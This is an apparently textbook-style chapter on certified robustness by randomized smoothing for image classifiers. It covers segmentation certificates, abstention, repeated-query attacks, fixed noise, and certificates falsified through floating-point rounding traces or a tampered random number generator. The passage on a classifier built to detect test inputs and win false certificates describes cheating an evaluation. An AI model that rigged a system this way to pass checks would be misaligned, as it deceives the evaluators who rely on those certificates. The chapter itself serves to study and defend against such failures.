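Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel, so a single image can have millions of certificates. Street scenes in the Cityscapes collection have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. With α = 0.001 for each pixel, the expected number of false certificates is up to about 2,100 per image.

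Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, consider and reject two direct solutions. The first treats the complete labelling of the image as a single class, but then changing one pixel's label produces a different class, and no class gets a majority. The second runs CERTIFY on each pixel with α divided by the number of pixels and reports the smallest radius, but then one unstable pixel spoils the result for the whole image.

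Fischer and colleagues' procedure, SEGCERTIFY, may abstain on individual pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ, such as 0.75, and the procedure labels a pixel only if it can show that the pixel's leading class has a probability above τ. All labelled pixels then share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25. The procedure uses the same noisy images for all pixels, so the errors are far from independent, but the correction it applies doesn't need independence.

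This correction, which Holm published in 1979, improves on the plain union bound. For each pixel, the procedure calculates how probable its vote count would be if the true share were only τ. It then sorts the pixels by this probability, smallest first. With N pixels, the first probability must be at most α/N, the second at most α/(N − 1), and so on until one exceeds its limit. The procedure abstains on that pixel and all later ones. The probability that it labels even one pixel in the image without justification is at most α.

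The stricter level again requires only a few more votes. With 100 noisy images and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested on its own at α = 0.001 needs 89 votes, and at the strictest level for two million pixels it needs 98. But a higher τ can make certification impossible. With 300 noisy images, even unanimous votes can't pass the first step if τ is above about 0.93. Fischer and colleagues observed this effect when accuracy declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

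On 100 Cityscapes images scaled down by half, SEGCERTIFY labelled 88 percent of pixels correctly with a certified radius of 0.17 and abstained on 6 percent. Since the 99.9 percent confidence applies to each image separately, the chance that at least one of the 100 images contains a false certificate could be almost 10 percent.

Fischer and colleagues also consider allowing a few errors. If the user accepts, say, one false pixel in an image, a related correction limits the probability of more than one. In a simulation with a million components, allowing a few errors greatly increased the number that the procedure could certify. A looser option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the claims made. This is closest to what a reader may take "99.9 percent" to mean, but Fischer and colleagues don't use it because they consider it too weak for certified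 robustness.

SEGCERTIFY counts robust pixels one at a time, as if the adversary could choose a different perturbation for each, but the adversary must attack all the pixels with a single perturbed image. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, use this to guarantee that more pixels keep their labels. This doesn't help if the noise is the same everywhere, because each pixel's certificate then depends only on the length of the perturbation, and one long perturbation exceeds many radii at once. They therefore label each region of the image using little noise nearby and more noise further away. The certificates for different regions then allow for different perturbations, so an adversary with a limited total length may be unable to exceed all of them at once.

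## What does the deployed classifier return, and when does it abstain?

As Lin and colleagues note, a deployed system has to estimate both the prediction of g and its radius by sampling. For each query, the system adds fresh noise to n copies of the input, runs f on them and answers according to the votes. Because the noise differs between runs, two runs on the same image can give different answers.

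Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, treat this finite vote as a separate classifier. They point out that the certificate applies to g, which "does not exist in practice", and that the finite vote behaves like g only as n grows without limit. For most images the difference hardly matters. If f returns "stop sign" on 98.9 percent of noisy copies, another class has almost no chance of winning a vote among 100 of them. The difference matters when the vote is close, and an adversary can make it close without leaving the certified ball.

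### How PREDICT decides

Cohen and colleagues' procedure for answering a query without computing a radius is called PREDICT. It needs f, σ, the input x, the number of copies n, and α:

1. Draw n noisy copies of x, run f on each and count the votes for every class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes. Call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Calculate how probable a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be if a fair coin had decided each of the n_A + n_B votes.
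4. If this probability is α or less, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose n = 100, α = 0.001 and all the votes go to two classes. A fair coin flipped 100 times produces a split of 67 to 33 or worse with probability 0.0009, and one of 66 to 34 or worse with probability 0.0018. PREDICT therefore returns the leading class only if it has at least 67 votes. With ten copies or fewer it always abstains, because even a unanimous result from ten fair coin flips has probability 0.002, which exceeds α.

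Cohen and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x). So α limits how often PREDICT returns a class other than g(x). It doesn't limit how often PREDICT abstains, although Fischer and colleagues describe it that way in their summary of the procedure. It also doesn't limit how often the returned class differs from the true label, since g may be wrong.

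### Testing the winner with its own votes

CERTIFY uses a separate sample to guess the leading class, because choosing a class and testing it on the same votes can double the failure probability. PREDICT uses the same votes for both steps. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) provides the test that allows this.

Hung and Fithian's example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in 2016. Donald Trump led with about 276 votes, Ted Cruz had about 214, and the rest went to eleven other options. To test whether Trump was really ahead, they ignore the other votes and calculate how often 490 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 276 to 214. This would happen 0.6 percent of the time, so at the usual 5 percent level they conclude that he was ahead. They prove that the two-sided test needs no further correction, however many candidates there are, even though any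 of the thirteen options could have come out ahead by luck and a poll tends to overstate the leader's support.

With two classes, the reason follows from the numbers above. If the classes are exactly tied, each has a probability of 0.00044 of getting at least 67 of 100 votes, and the two-sided test counts both possibilities. More classes mean more possible false winners, but only one class can win in any run. Hung and Fithian prove that if the winner is not the truly most popular class, it passes the test with probability at most α.

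Proposition 1 follows directly, because PREDICT returns a wrong class only if that class leads the count and passes the test, and the second condition alone has probability at most α. Hung and Fithian's own bound is slightly better. With K classes, the true leader wins the count with probability at least 1/K, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most α(1 − 1/K). This barely changes the bound for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but halves it for two classes. A one-sided test at level α would therefore be enough with two classes, as *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) also shows for two normally distributed measurements. With 100 copies, the leading class would then need 66 votes instead of 67.

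### A clear lead and a proven majority

PREDICT abstains when the leading class isn't clearly ahead of the runner-up, while CERTIFY abstains when its lower bound on p_A is at most one half. Either procedure may answer where the other abstains.

Suppose the leading class has 45 percent of the votes, the runner-up has 30 percent, and several other classes share the rest. With 1,000 copies, PREDICT returns the leading class about 99 percent of the time. CERTIFY almost always abstains, and drawing more copies doesn't help, because the leading class's true share is below half.

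Suppose there are two classes and the leading class has a probability of 60 percent under the noise. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY certifies a radius of about a quarter of σ. With 100 copies, PREDICT abstains on the same image about 91 percent of the time, because the leading class seldom gets the 67 votes it needs. The deployed system can therefore abstain on an image that has a valid certificate, even if nobody has tampered with the image.

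An abstention counts as a failure in certified accuracy, even at radius zero, where certified accuracy is usually called the accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Súkeník and colleagues conclude from their breakdown that abstentions may lower this accuracy more than wrong answers do.

For other purposes, counting abstentions can be misleading. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect private information, reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, since hiding them would overstate the guarantee. But when it tests whether attackers can extract information from the model's answers, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the classifier abstained, and the defence would look better than it is.

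### Abstention on ordinary images

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Copies per prediction | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

One sentence in their appendix gives the abstention rate for 10,000 copies as 4 percent, but the detailed results and the main text both give 1 percent. To check whether PREDICT agreed with g, they used the class predicted most often across 100,000 copies as a stand-in for g. The disagreement rate rounded to zero percent in every row.

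Most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g misclassified. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 cuts abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 4 become correct answers and 7 become wrong ones. A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000 on the hardware Cohen and colleagues used, and they conclude that using only 100 copies loses little accuracy. The smaller sample may even be better for a system that can pass difficult images to a person, because the system abstains on many images it would otherwise get wrong.

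A system could also start with 100 copies and draw 10,000 more only if the first vote is undecided, dividing α between the two stages. At the abstention rates in the table, this would average roughly 1,300 copies per image.

These rates are for unattacked images. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) found that PREDICT's accuracy under attack rose with the number of copies, because it abstained less often. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared 1, 25 and 100 copies at σ = 0.5, also under attack. With a single copy there is no test, so the classifier never abstains, and its accuracy was sometimes slightly higher than with 100 copies. That paper infers that one can skip the test in practice without losing accuracy. But a system that always guesses will naturally score well if abstentions count as errors,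 and a single noisy copy gives no assurance that the answer is g's.

### Wrong answers inside a true radius

Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can force PREDICT to abstain with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius. Such a perturbation leaves the correct class with just over half the votes, so g's output doesn't change, but a small sample isn't enough to determine which class is ahead.

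The stop sign example shows how large the effect can be. Its figures come from the vote-share formula and the binomial distribution, not from a published experiment. With σ = 0.5 and a p_A of exactly 0.989, the certified radius is 1.145. A worst-case perturbation of length 1.1 leaves "stop sign" with 53.6 percent of the votes, and the other 46.4 percent go to a single class, such as "yield sign".

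The next table compares PREDICT at α = 0.001 with a majority vote, which always returns the class with the most votes. Park and colleagues describe the prediction step of smoothing as this simpler vote.

| Copies per prediction | Votes PREDICT needs | PREDICT returns "stop sign" | PREDICT abstains | Bare majority returns "yield sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 553 | 15% | 85% | 1% |
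| 10,000 | about 5,165 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | practically never |

With 100 copies, PREDICT almost always abstains. A simple majority vote is wrong about 20 percent of the time and tied another 6 percent. With 10,000 copies, both methods return "stop sign" almost every time.

The certificate is true in every row because 53.6 percent is a majority, so g still returns "stop sign". The wrong answers come from the small sample taken when the query arrives. Drawing more copies during certification would not prevent them, because the 100,000 copies that CERTIFY used give the deployed system no information about the votes at the perturbed image.

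Cohen and colleagues' attack beyond the radius suggested that real networks are usually less vulnerable than this worst case, so for many images a perturbation just inside the radius probably leaves a clear majority. But a certificate based only on the vote share at x can't rule out the worst case.

The harm from a forced abstention depends on what happens next. If a person checks the image, the attacker has only caused extra work. A car that gets no answer about a stop sign may be no safer than one that gets the wrong answer. An operator might treat an abstention as a sign of attack, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information on which a user can act. With 100 copies, abstention would be a poor alarm, because PREDICT abstained on 12 percent of ordinary ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies, false alarms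 would be rarer, but the attack in the table would no longer cause an abstention.

### A radius with a margin

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a lead large enough for the deployed vote to detect, but they don't work this out.

If we require the guaranteed vote share to be at least t and solve for the length of the perturbation, we get the same formula as for the "Unsafe" verdicts, but now with t above one half:

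R_t = σ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(t) )

With t = 1/2 this is the ordinary radius. A higher t gives a smaller radius and a clearer majority everywhere inside it.

The choice of t depends on how the deployed system votes. PREDICT with 1,000 copies and α = 0.001 needs 553 votes. A class with a true share of 0.60 gets 600 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.5, and reaches 553 in 99.9 percent of runs. For the stop sign, t = 0.60 gives a radius of about 1.02. For other sample sizes, a 99.9 percent chance of the right answer requires the following:

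| Copies per prediction | t for PREDICT | Radius for PREDICT | t for a bare majority | Radius for a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 1.13 |

These thresholds are sufficient for any number of classes, because if the remaining votes are spread over several classes, the runner-up has fewer of them and the leader passes the test more easily.

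The bare majority vote has a larger radius than PREDICT because it never abstains. Beyond that radius, though, it may often return a wrong class, while PREDICT mostly abstains.

No finite number of copies covers the whole ball of radius R. For PREDICT with the settings above, the number needed at distance r from x is roughly

n ≈ 64 · ( σ / (R − r) )²

Halving the remaining gap therefore takes four times as many copies. To get within 0.01 of the stop sign's radius, the system would need about 160,000 copies for each prediction, more than CERTIFY used for the certificate.

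A developer can now say that the deployed system, PREDICT with 1,000 copies, returns "stop sign" with probability at least 99.9 percent for any perturbation shorter than 1.02 that is chosen before the query's noise is drawn. If p_A is a lower bound from CERTIFY, there is also a chance of at most 0.1 percent that the bound is too high. That error could happen only once, at certification, but it would affect every later query, whereas the vote has a new chance of failing on each query.

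Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a more general result that includes this formula. Their smoothed classifier averages the scores that f gives each class instead of counting votes, and they certify a radius within which the chosen class's average score stays above a threshold. If every score is 0 or 1, the scores are votes and their first theorem gives R_t. They also get larger radii by using the full distribution of scores. In their example, f gives the top class a score of exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy. A certificate based only on the average must allow for scores of 1 on 55 percent of the copies and 0 on the rest, so its radius is small. The full distribution rules this case out and gives a much larger radius. For plain votes, the average already determines the distribution, so using the full distribution doesn't increase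 the radius.

Fischer and colleagues also build abstention into the exact classifier, so even with unlimited samples, their ideal segmentation model abstains on any pixel whose top class has a share no greater than the threshold τ. Their theorem states that a labelled pixel keeps its label throughout the shared radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). However, the proof shows only that the same class stays in the lead, and the model may abstain at the perturbed image. With τ = 0.75 and a true top-class share of 0.76, a worst-case perturbation near the limit of this radius reduces the share to about 51 percent, well below τ. The proof therefore guarantees that no perturbation within the radius makes the model return a different class. Guaranteeing that the model still returns a label requires the radius R_t with t = τ, which is only 0.03σ in this example.

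Cullen and colleagues describe certificates based on Lipschitz bounds. Their definition explicitly states that two inputs within the certified distance cannot receive different classes, but either may receive an abstention. The same wording would suit PREDICT if it added that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α for each vote.

### Asking again

Proposition 1 applies to each query separately. An attacker who can submit the same image many times gets a new vote each time and needs only one of them to be wrong.

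Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a random classifier is right with probability p on each query, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. They collected 100,000 votes on each CIFAR-10 test image, divided them into groups of n and took the majority in each group, with no option to abstain. Even though the attacker didn't alter the images, the share classified correctly on every attempt fell as the number of attempts grew, for every n they tried, including 100.

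Repetition alone can't do much against an image like the unperturbed stop sign, on which a vote of 100 copies practically never fails. Repetition works when the vote is close, and an attacker can make it close by perturbing the image. With a perturbation of length 1.0, each noisy copy of the stop sign is still classified correctly with a probability of at least 61.4 percent. In the worst case, a bare majority vote of 100 copies then returns the wrong class about 0.8 percent of the time. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 55 percent, although the perturbation is well inside the certified ball.

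Maho and colleagues propose a definition of adversarial examples that fits random classifiers better. An input is an adversarial example of level P_a if the finite vote on it differs from g's answer at the original image with probability at least P_a. They argue that attackers will want a level above one half, which puts the nearest such example beyond the certified radius. This is reasonable if the attacker gets one attempt, but an attacker with a hundred may accept a level of 1 percent and can then stay inside the radius.

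Repeating a query is much less likely to produce a wrong answer with PREDICT than with a bare vote, but it still can. If the correct class gets only just over half the votes on average, PREDICT with 100 copies returns the wrong class about four times in 10,000 queries, so the chance of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 queries is about 35 percent. An operator can lower this risk by reducing α, though PREDICT will then abstain more often. With α at one in a million, the leading class needs 75 votes out of 100 instead of 67, and the total probability of a wrong answer over 1,000 repetitions is at most 0.001.

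Other defences have a different problem with repeated queries. *ADS-C* (2026), a method for keeping others from copying a model through its answers, avoids fresh randomness because an attacker could average it away and recover the original outputs. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which protects a model against attackers who search for adversarial examples by querying its scores, is also deterministic by default. Its random version switches between two outputs, and an attacker could repeat a query until both appear. The paper says this takes five queries on average when the outputs are equally likely. The correct figure is three, which slightly strengthens the argument. Averaging does less damage to smoothing, because an attacker who combines many answers only learns what g returns, and the theorem already holds even if the attacker knows g completely. The remaining weakness is sampling error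 in the individual votes.

Random answers can also make an attack harder. Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers on 200 images with three "black-box" methods, which see only the returned labels, using up to 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks found perturbations at least 30 times longer than the certified radii. The classifiers were more robust against all three methods when they used fewer copies, whereas certification requires many. These methods find the boundary between two classes by repeatedly halving an interval, and a random answer near the boundary sends the search in the wrong direction.

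This result is consistent with that of Lucas and colleagues. Maho's attackers have to find a perturbation from the labels alone, and noisy labels make that harder. An attacker who knows the network can compute a perturbation without searching for the boundary, then submit it repeatedly. The 30-fold gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially since Cohen and colleagues, who used knowledge of the network to attack a different smoothed classifier, often succeeded within twice the certified radius.

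### Fixing the noise in advance

A defender can stop an attacker from benefiting from repeated queries by drawing the n noise vectors once and reusing them for every query. Lucas and colleagues call this "Deterministic Smoothing". The same image then always gets the same answer. On average, accuracy on the first attempt is the same as with fresh noise, and accuracy doesn't fall as the attacker repeats the query.

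However, the fixed vote still makes errors, and an honest user who resubmits a misclassified image gets the same wrong answer. *ADS-C* accepts a similar fixed set of errors in one of its variants and argues that this is better than a public service giving inconsistent answers.

The larger difficulty is that Theorem 1 doesn't cover the fixed vote. Call the fixed noise vectors ε₁ to ε_n. The deployed function is now

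h(x) = the most frequent class among f(x + ε₁), …, f(x + ε_n)

The fixed vote is deterministic, like g, but it is a different function. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the overlap between two continuous distributions of noisy copies. The fixed vote depends on n separate points around x and n others around x + δ, and these two sets have no points in common.

The guarantee can fail completely. For example, given any perturbation δ, however short, let f return class B at the n points x + δ + ε_i and class A everywhere else. Gaussian noise hits those n points with probability zero, so p_A = 1 and g returns A everywhere, with an unlimited radius. But h returns A at x and B at x + δ, where all n noisy samples are classified as B.

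This f was designed with knowledge of the noise, and a network trained before the noise was drawn won't resemble it. But the adversary can search for a perturbation after the noise is fixed, and may learn what the noise is. The fixed draw must give the right answer for every perturbation at once, whereas with fresh noise it is enough that, for each perturbation, nearly every draw gives the right answer.

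This stronger condition is achievable if the number of possible perturbations is finite. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, present a general technique for making a randomized classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness. They argue that important decisions should give the same label, and the same certified radius, each time. The number of copies that a fixed vote needs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers. If a class has a true share of at least t, the probability that it fails to win a majority of n votes is at most exp(−2n(t − ½)²). For M possible inputs, the union bound gives

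n ≥ ln(M/α) / ( 2(t − ½)² )

The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of M, but M is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^3,072 possible images. With t = 0.60 and α = 0.001, the formula gives about 850,000 copies. For an ImageNet picture of 150,528 numbers, it gives about 42 million. A fixed vote of this size would, with 99.9 percent confidence in the one draw, agree with g on every possible image where the top class has at least 60 percent of the votes. The radius R_t with t = 0.60 would then hold for the deployed function itself, even against an adversary who knows the noise. But each prediction would take more than eight times as much computation as a certificate does now for CIFAR-10, and several hundred times as much for ImageNet.

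Tests with attacks suggest that much smaller fixed votes are hard to exploit. Lucas and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10 against smoothing with fixed noise and with random noise. With about five or more noisy copies of the input, the two versions were equally robust. The researchers conclude that the robustness they measured comes from combining several answers around the input, not from the randomness. A stronger attack might still find perturbations suited to the particular fixed noise.

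A compromise is to compute the noise from the input and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same image produces the same noise and gains an attacker nothing. But the attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by a single brightness step, a perturbation of length 0.004, so the operator must still choose α with many attempts in mind. The key must also stay secret and the noise unpredictable. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that attackers can target the random number generator itself.

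## Can a certificate be wrong for reasons other than unlucky sampling?

Yes, because the failure probability α covers only unlucky draws. The guarantee Cohen and colleagues proved for CERTIFY also requires the noise and the base classifier to behave as the proof assumes. If they don't, a certificate can be false every time someone computes it, however small α is.

The proof relies on four assumptions that α does not cover:

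- The noise is exactly Gaussian, with the stated σ.
- The draws are independent of each other.
- The computer adds the noise to the input without error.
- The base classifier f handles each noisy copy on its own, with no memory of earlier calls.

Theorem 1 allows f to be random, but its answer on one copy must not depend on the other copies. Voráček and Hein describe an f that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 from then on. CERTIFY makes 100,100 calls per image, so the first nine images all get unanimous votes for class 0 and a radius of 3.81σ. From the eleventh image on, every call returns class 1. A network can also break this assumption by accident, for instance if it rescales each copy using the average of its batch.

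A certificate can also be wrong because the noise draws are not independent. Suppose a programming error makes the computer use every noise vector 100 times. The 100,000 votes then contain only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, but CERTIFY computes its lower bound on p_A as if all 100,000 were independent. If the true p_A is 0.99, the bound exceeds p_A in about 46 percent of runs instead of at most 0.1 percent.

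### How rounding leaves a trace

Computers usually store a number in 32 or 64 bits, so they can represent only finitely many numbers and round the result of every addition to one of them. These numbers are closer together near zero.

Voráček and Hein illustrate the consequences with a toy 8-bit format in which numbers are 0.125 apart between 2 and 4 and 0.25 apart between 4 and 8. Suppose the input is 6.5. Adding noise of −4.5 gives 2, and adding −4.25, the next available number, gives 2.25. The format can store 2.125, but no noise value produces it from 6.5. Anyone who sees a noisy value of 2.125 therefore knows that the input was not 6.5.

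A base classifier can make use of this. For a fixed number a, Voráček and Hein define

f(z) = 1 if (z − a) + a = z, and 0 otherwise

In exact arithmetic the equation always holds, so *f* returns 1 everywhere. On a computer, rounding sometimes makes the left side differ from *z* in the last digits. A noisy copy of *a* almost always satisfies the equation, because it is already the result of adding some number to *a*. Noisy copies of other inputs fail much more often.

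Voráček and Hein tried this with a = 210/255, or about 0.82, and σ = 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of a got class 1. The certified radius was 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson and 1.26 with a simple but weaker bound. But the input 0 is 0.82 away from a, well inside the certified ball. Only 46 percent of its noisy copies got class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there.

The true vote share at a is practically 1 and the lower confidence bound is below it, so sampling did not cause the error. The certificate would be true in exact arithmetic, where f returns 1 everywhere, but it is false for the system the computer actually runs.

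### False certificates for a thousand images

For an image, we can apply the same test to each of its numbers and pass a noisy copy only if every number passes. This makes the test extremely sensitive. Voráček and Hein took every CIFAR-10 test image and raised 512 of its 3,072 numbers, chosen at random, by one brightness step, a perturbation of length less than 0.09. With σ = 1, practically all noisy copies of each original image passed, which is enough for a radius of 3.81, but at most 20 percent of the noisy copies of each altered image did.

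They then built a complete classifier, f, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. f stores all 1,000 images. If a noisy copy carries the trace of a stored image, f returns that image's correct class. Otherwise, f's output depends only on whether the first number in the copy is high or low.

The usual procedure certifies the correct class for all 1,000 images at radius 3, with α = 0.001, but every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The perturbation lowers almost every number by one brightness step, which erases the trace, and changes the first number by 240 steps, which decides the vote. Its length is about 0.97. Two such perturbations, one for each class, are enough for all the images.

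Ordinary training would not produce this classifier, but one can build its test for traces from the same simple layers as a standard network. Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could combine the classifier with a normal network to get impressive certificates on a test set it knew in advance, while the system behaved normally on other images. They compare this to the car manufacturers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

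### Why more copies do not help

The proof of Theorem 1 requires the cloud of noisy copies around x to overlap with the cloud around x + δ, as exact Gaussian clouds do. For example, with σ = 1, changing half the numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by two brightness steps moves the cloud by about 0.31, and the old and new clouds still share about 88 percent of their probability.

Rounding almost eliminates this overlap. For single brightness values, Voráček and Hein searched for a second value, at most two steps away, that produces different rounded results. For all but the darkest values, they found one that could have produced at most 99 percent of the first value's noisy copies. Across 1,536 numbers, the overlap shrinks to 0.99^1,536, or about 2 in 10 million. If we draw 100,000 noisy copies of the original image, there is about a 2 percent chance that any of them could also be a noisy copy of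 the altered image.

Without further assumptions about f, we can therefore infer almost nothing about the votes around x + δ from the votes around x. Drawing more copies doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the vote share at x more precise, and that estimate was already correct. In the one-dimensional example, using a million copies instead of 100,000 would even raise the false radius from 1.9 to about 2.2. Storing numbers with more digits doesn't solve the problem either, since the example also works with 64-bit numbers.

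Voráček and Hein considered treating the rounding error as a second adversary that can change every number in a noisy copy by about 10⁻⁸. CERTIFY would then count a vote only if f provably gives the same answer despite such changes. But the standard bound on how much a deep network can amplify a small change is the product of the bounds for its layers. For the networks they considered, this product is between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, far too large to be useful.

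### Drawing rounded noise directly

Their solution is to make the addition exact. A stored image consists of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose the system rounds every noisy number to the nearest whole number before passing it to f. We can treat the rounding as part of the base classifier, just like a denoiser, so Theorem 1 still applies.

If a pixel has the value v, and σ is measured in brightness steps, then the rounded noisy value is m with probability

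Φ( (m + ½ − v)/σ ) − Φ( (m − ½ − v)/σ )

The computer can therefore skip the Gaussian number. It draws whole-number noise with the right probabilities and adds it to the pixel without rounding error.

To draw this noise, the system first computes a table that divides the whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 into intervals, one for each possible noise value. Computing the table requires high-precision arithmetic and took about four minutes for CIFAR-10, but the system needs to do it only once. It then draws a whole number from this range, with all values equally likely, and looks up its interval. It could assign the wrong noise value only if the number falls exactly on a boundary. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that this happens even once is below 4 in a million, and the procedure counts any affected copy as a vote against the leading class. The noise then relies only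 on the assumption that the system has access to fair coin tosses.

With this repair, the one-dimensional example gets a radius of only 0.6, which is valid because the other class is 0.82 away. The perturbations that fooled the 1,000-image classifier are no longer inside the certified balls. If the tester reuses the noise across images, the repaired procedure is practically as fast as the usual one.

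For ordinary trained networks, the repair makes almost no difference. Voráček and Hein certified 500 CIFAR-10 images both ways with 100,000 copies each. Some of the certified accuracies were:

| Noise level and radius | Usual procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| σ = 0.50, radius 1.0 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| σ = 1.00, radius 2.0 | 11.0% | 11.2% |

In this experiment, the two procedures differed by at most two images at every noise level and radius. With another set of CIFAR-10 networks, the difference reached five images at one radius, in favour of the repaired procedure.

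These results suggest that normally trained networks don't respond to traces of rounding. They don't prove that the older certificates are true, because the two procedures could agree on the totals even if the usual one were unsound for some images. But the repair has almost no downside for images, so it makes sense to use it.

Inputs that aren't whole numbers need an extra step. One can round the input to a fine grid, certify the rounded input, and subtract its distance to the original input from the certified radius. For an input of 3,072 numbers and a grid spacing of 1/1,000, this distance is at most 0.028. Voráček and Hein give 0.055, twice the value of their own formula.

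### The same network on different hardware

The repair doesn't change the arithmetic inside f. Theorem 1 makes no assumptions about how f works, so rounding errors inside the network are harmless as long as the deployed system runs the same f. But the same weights can give slightly different classifiers on two machines. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the result of adding several floating-point numbers depends on their order, which can vary on parallel processors.

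*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) studies this problem for methods that verify networks directly. It concludes that a verifier that is sound in theory can miss outputs the deployed network produces, and that every verifier known to its authors has this weakness.

With smoothing, we can bound the effect on the certificate by measuring how often two versions of f disagree on noisy copies of x. If they disagree on at most a share η of the copies, their top-class probabilities differ by at most η. For the stop sign, disagreement on 0.1 percent of the copies would lower the bound on p_A from 0.989 to 0.988 and the radius from 1.145 to 1.129. A developer can also avoid the problem by running CERTIFY on the deployment hardware.

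### Compromised random numbers

Computers rarely have enough truly random numbers for smoothing, so they use pseudorandom numbers, calculated from a starting value. Voráček and Hein consider it reasonable to require a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. In their timing experiments, they assumed that the generator built into the machine-learning library PyTorch was good enough. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, PyTorch's default generator uses a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed, although it passed all the standard tests.

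That paper also studies an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator but not with the network, the image or the certification code. CERTIFY then estimates vote shares under noise that does not have the intended distribution. The attacker can make the reported radii too large, so that fragile predictions look robust, or too small, so that the user wastes computing time or rejects good predictions. Lowering α does not prevent this, because the confidence bound is still computed from votes collected under the tampered noise.

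In the most extreme case, the reported radius was 81 times the original, but the original was very small. The experiment used 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, so no reported radius could exceed 0.80, and the original radius for that image must have been below 0.01. The effect extended beyond such images. The same attack increased the radius by a factor of at least 1.5 for 28 percent of the images that kept their predicted class.

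NIST designed a suite of statistical tests for random number generators used in cryptography. These tests clearly detected the subtler attacks only in sequences of more than 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for some tests is 100 bits. A common test for whether numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, applied to 5,000 samples, also missed one of the attacks at NIST's usual threshold.

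The paper argues that machine learning needs its own randomness standards, because cryptographers mainly want unpredictable numbers, while smoothing needs numbers with the right distribution. A secure generator isn't enough if someone has altered the software that turns its output into Gaussian noise. The standards should therefore treat that software as security-critical and require tests of the Gaussian numbers themselves. The paper suggests running several tests on samples of about 100,000 numbers, since no single test reliably caught every attack. These checks are too slow to run continuously (NIST's suite alone takes hours), so evaluators may need one set of tests for approving a system and another for detecting attacks while it runs.

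### What proves a certificate false

Showing that a certificate is wrong requires statistical evidence that the smoothed classifier g itself returns a different class at some point inside the certified radius. A wrong answer from the deployed system at that point is not enough, because it may be a sampling error.

This became a point of dispute over *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022), which reports a search for rounding errors in several kinds of certificates. Some of its counterexamples involve no sampling. For a two-class linear classifier, the exact robust radius is the distance to the boundary, and Jin and colleagues found images for which the computer had rounded this distance up. One handwritten digit had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, but a perturbation with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 changed its class. Even when they replaced the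 computed length with a guaranteed upper limit, they found counterexamples for about 5 percent of randomly generated linear classifiers in high dimensions.

They remove these errors with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits that are certain to contain the true value. In smoothing, this can protect the step that converts vote counts into a radius. Khilji and colleagues use it this way in one experiment, but note that it doesn't check how the computer generated the noise or ran the network.

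Jin and colleagues also reported violations for randomized smoothing. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and certified about 2,100 images with α = 0.001. For each image, they found a perturbation that changed the answer of the base classifier f, then made 1,000 variants of it that differed only in the last digits. They classified each variant by majority vote over noisy copies, and counted the attack as successful if any variant within the certified radius was assigned to the other class.

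| Noise level | Successes with 100 copies | Successes with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 5 of 2,111 (0.24%) | 1 of 2,115 (0.05%) |
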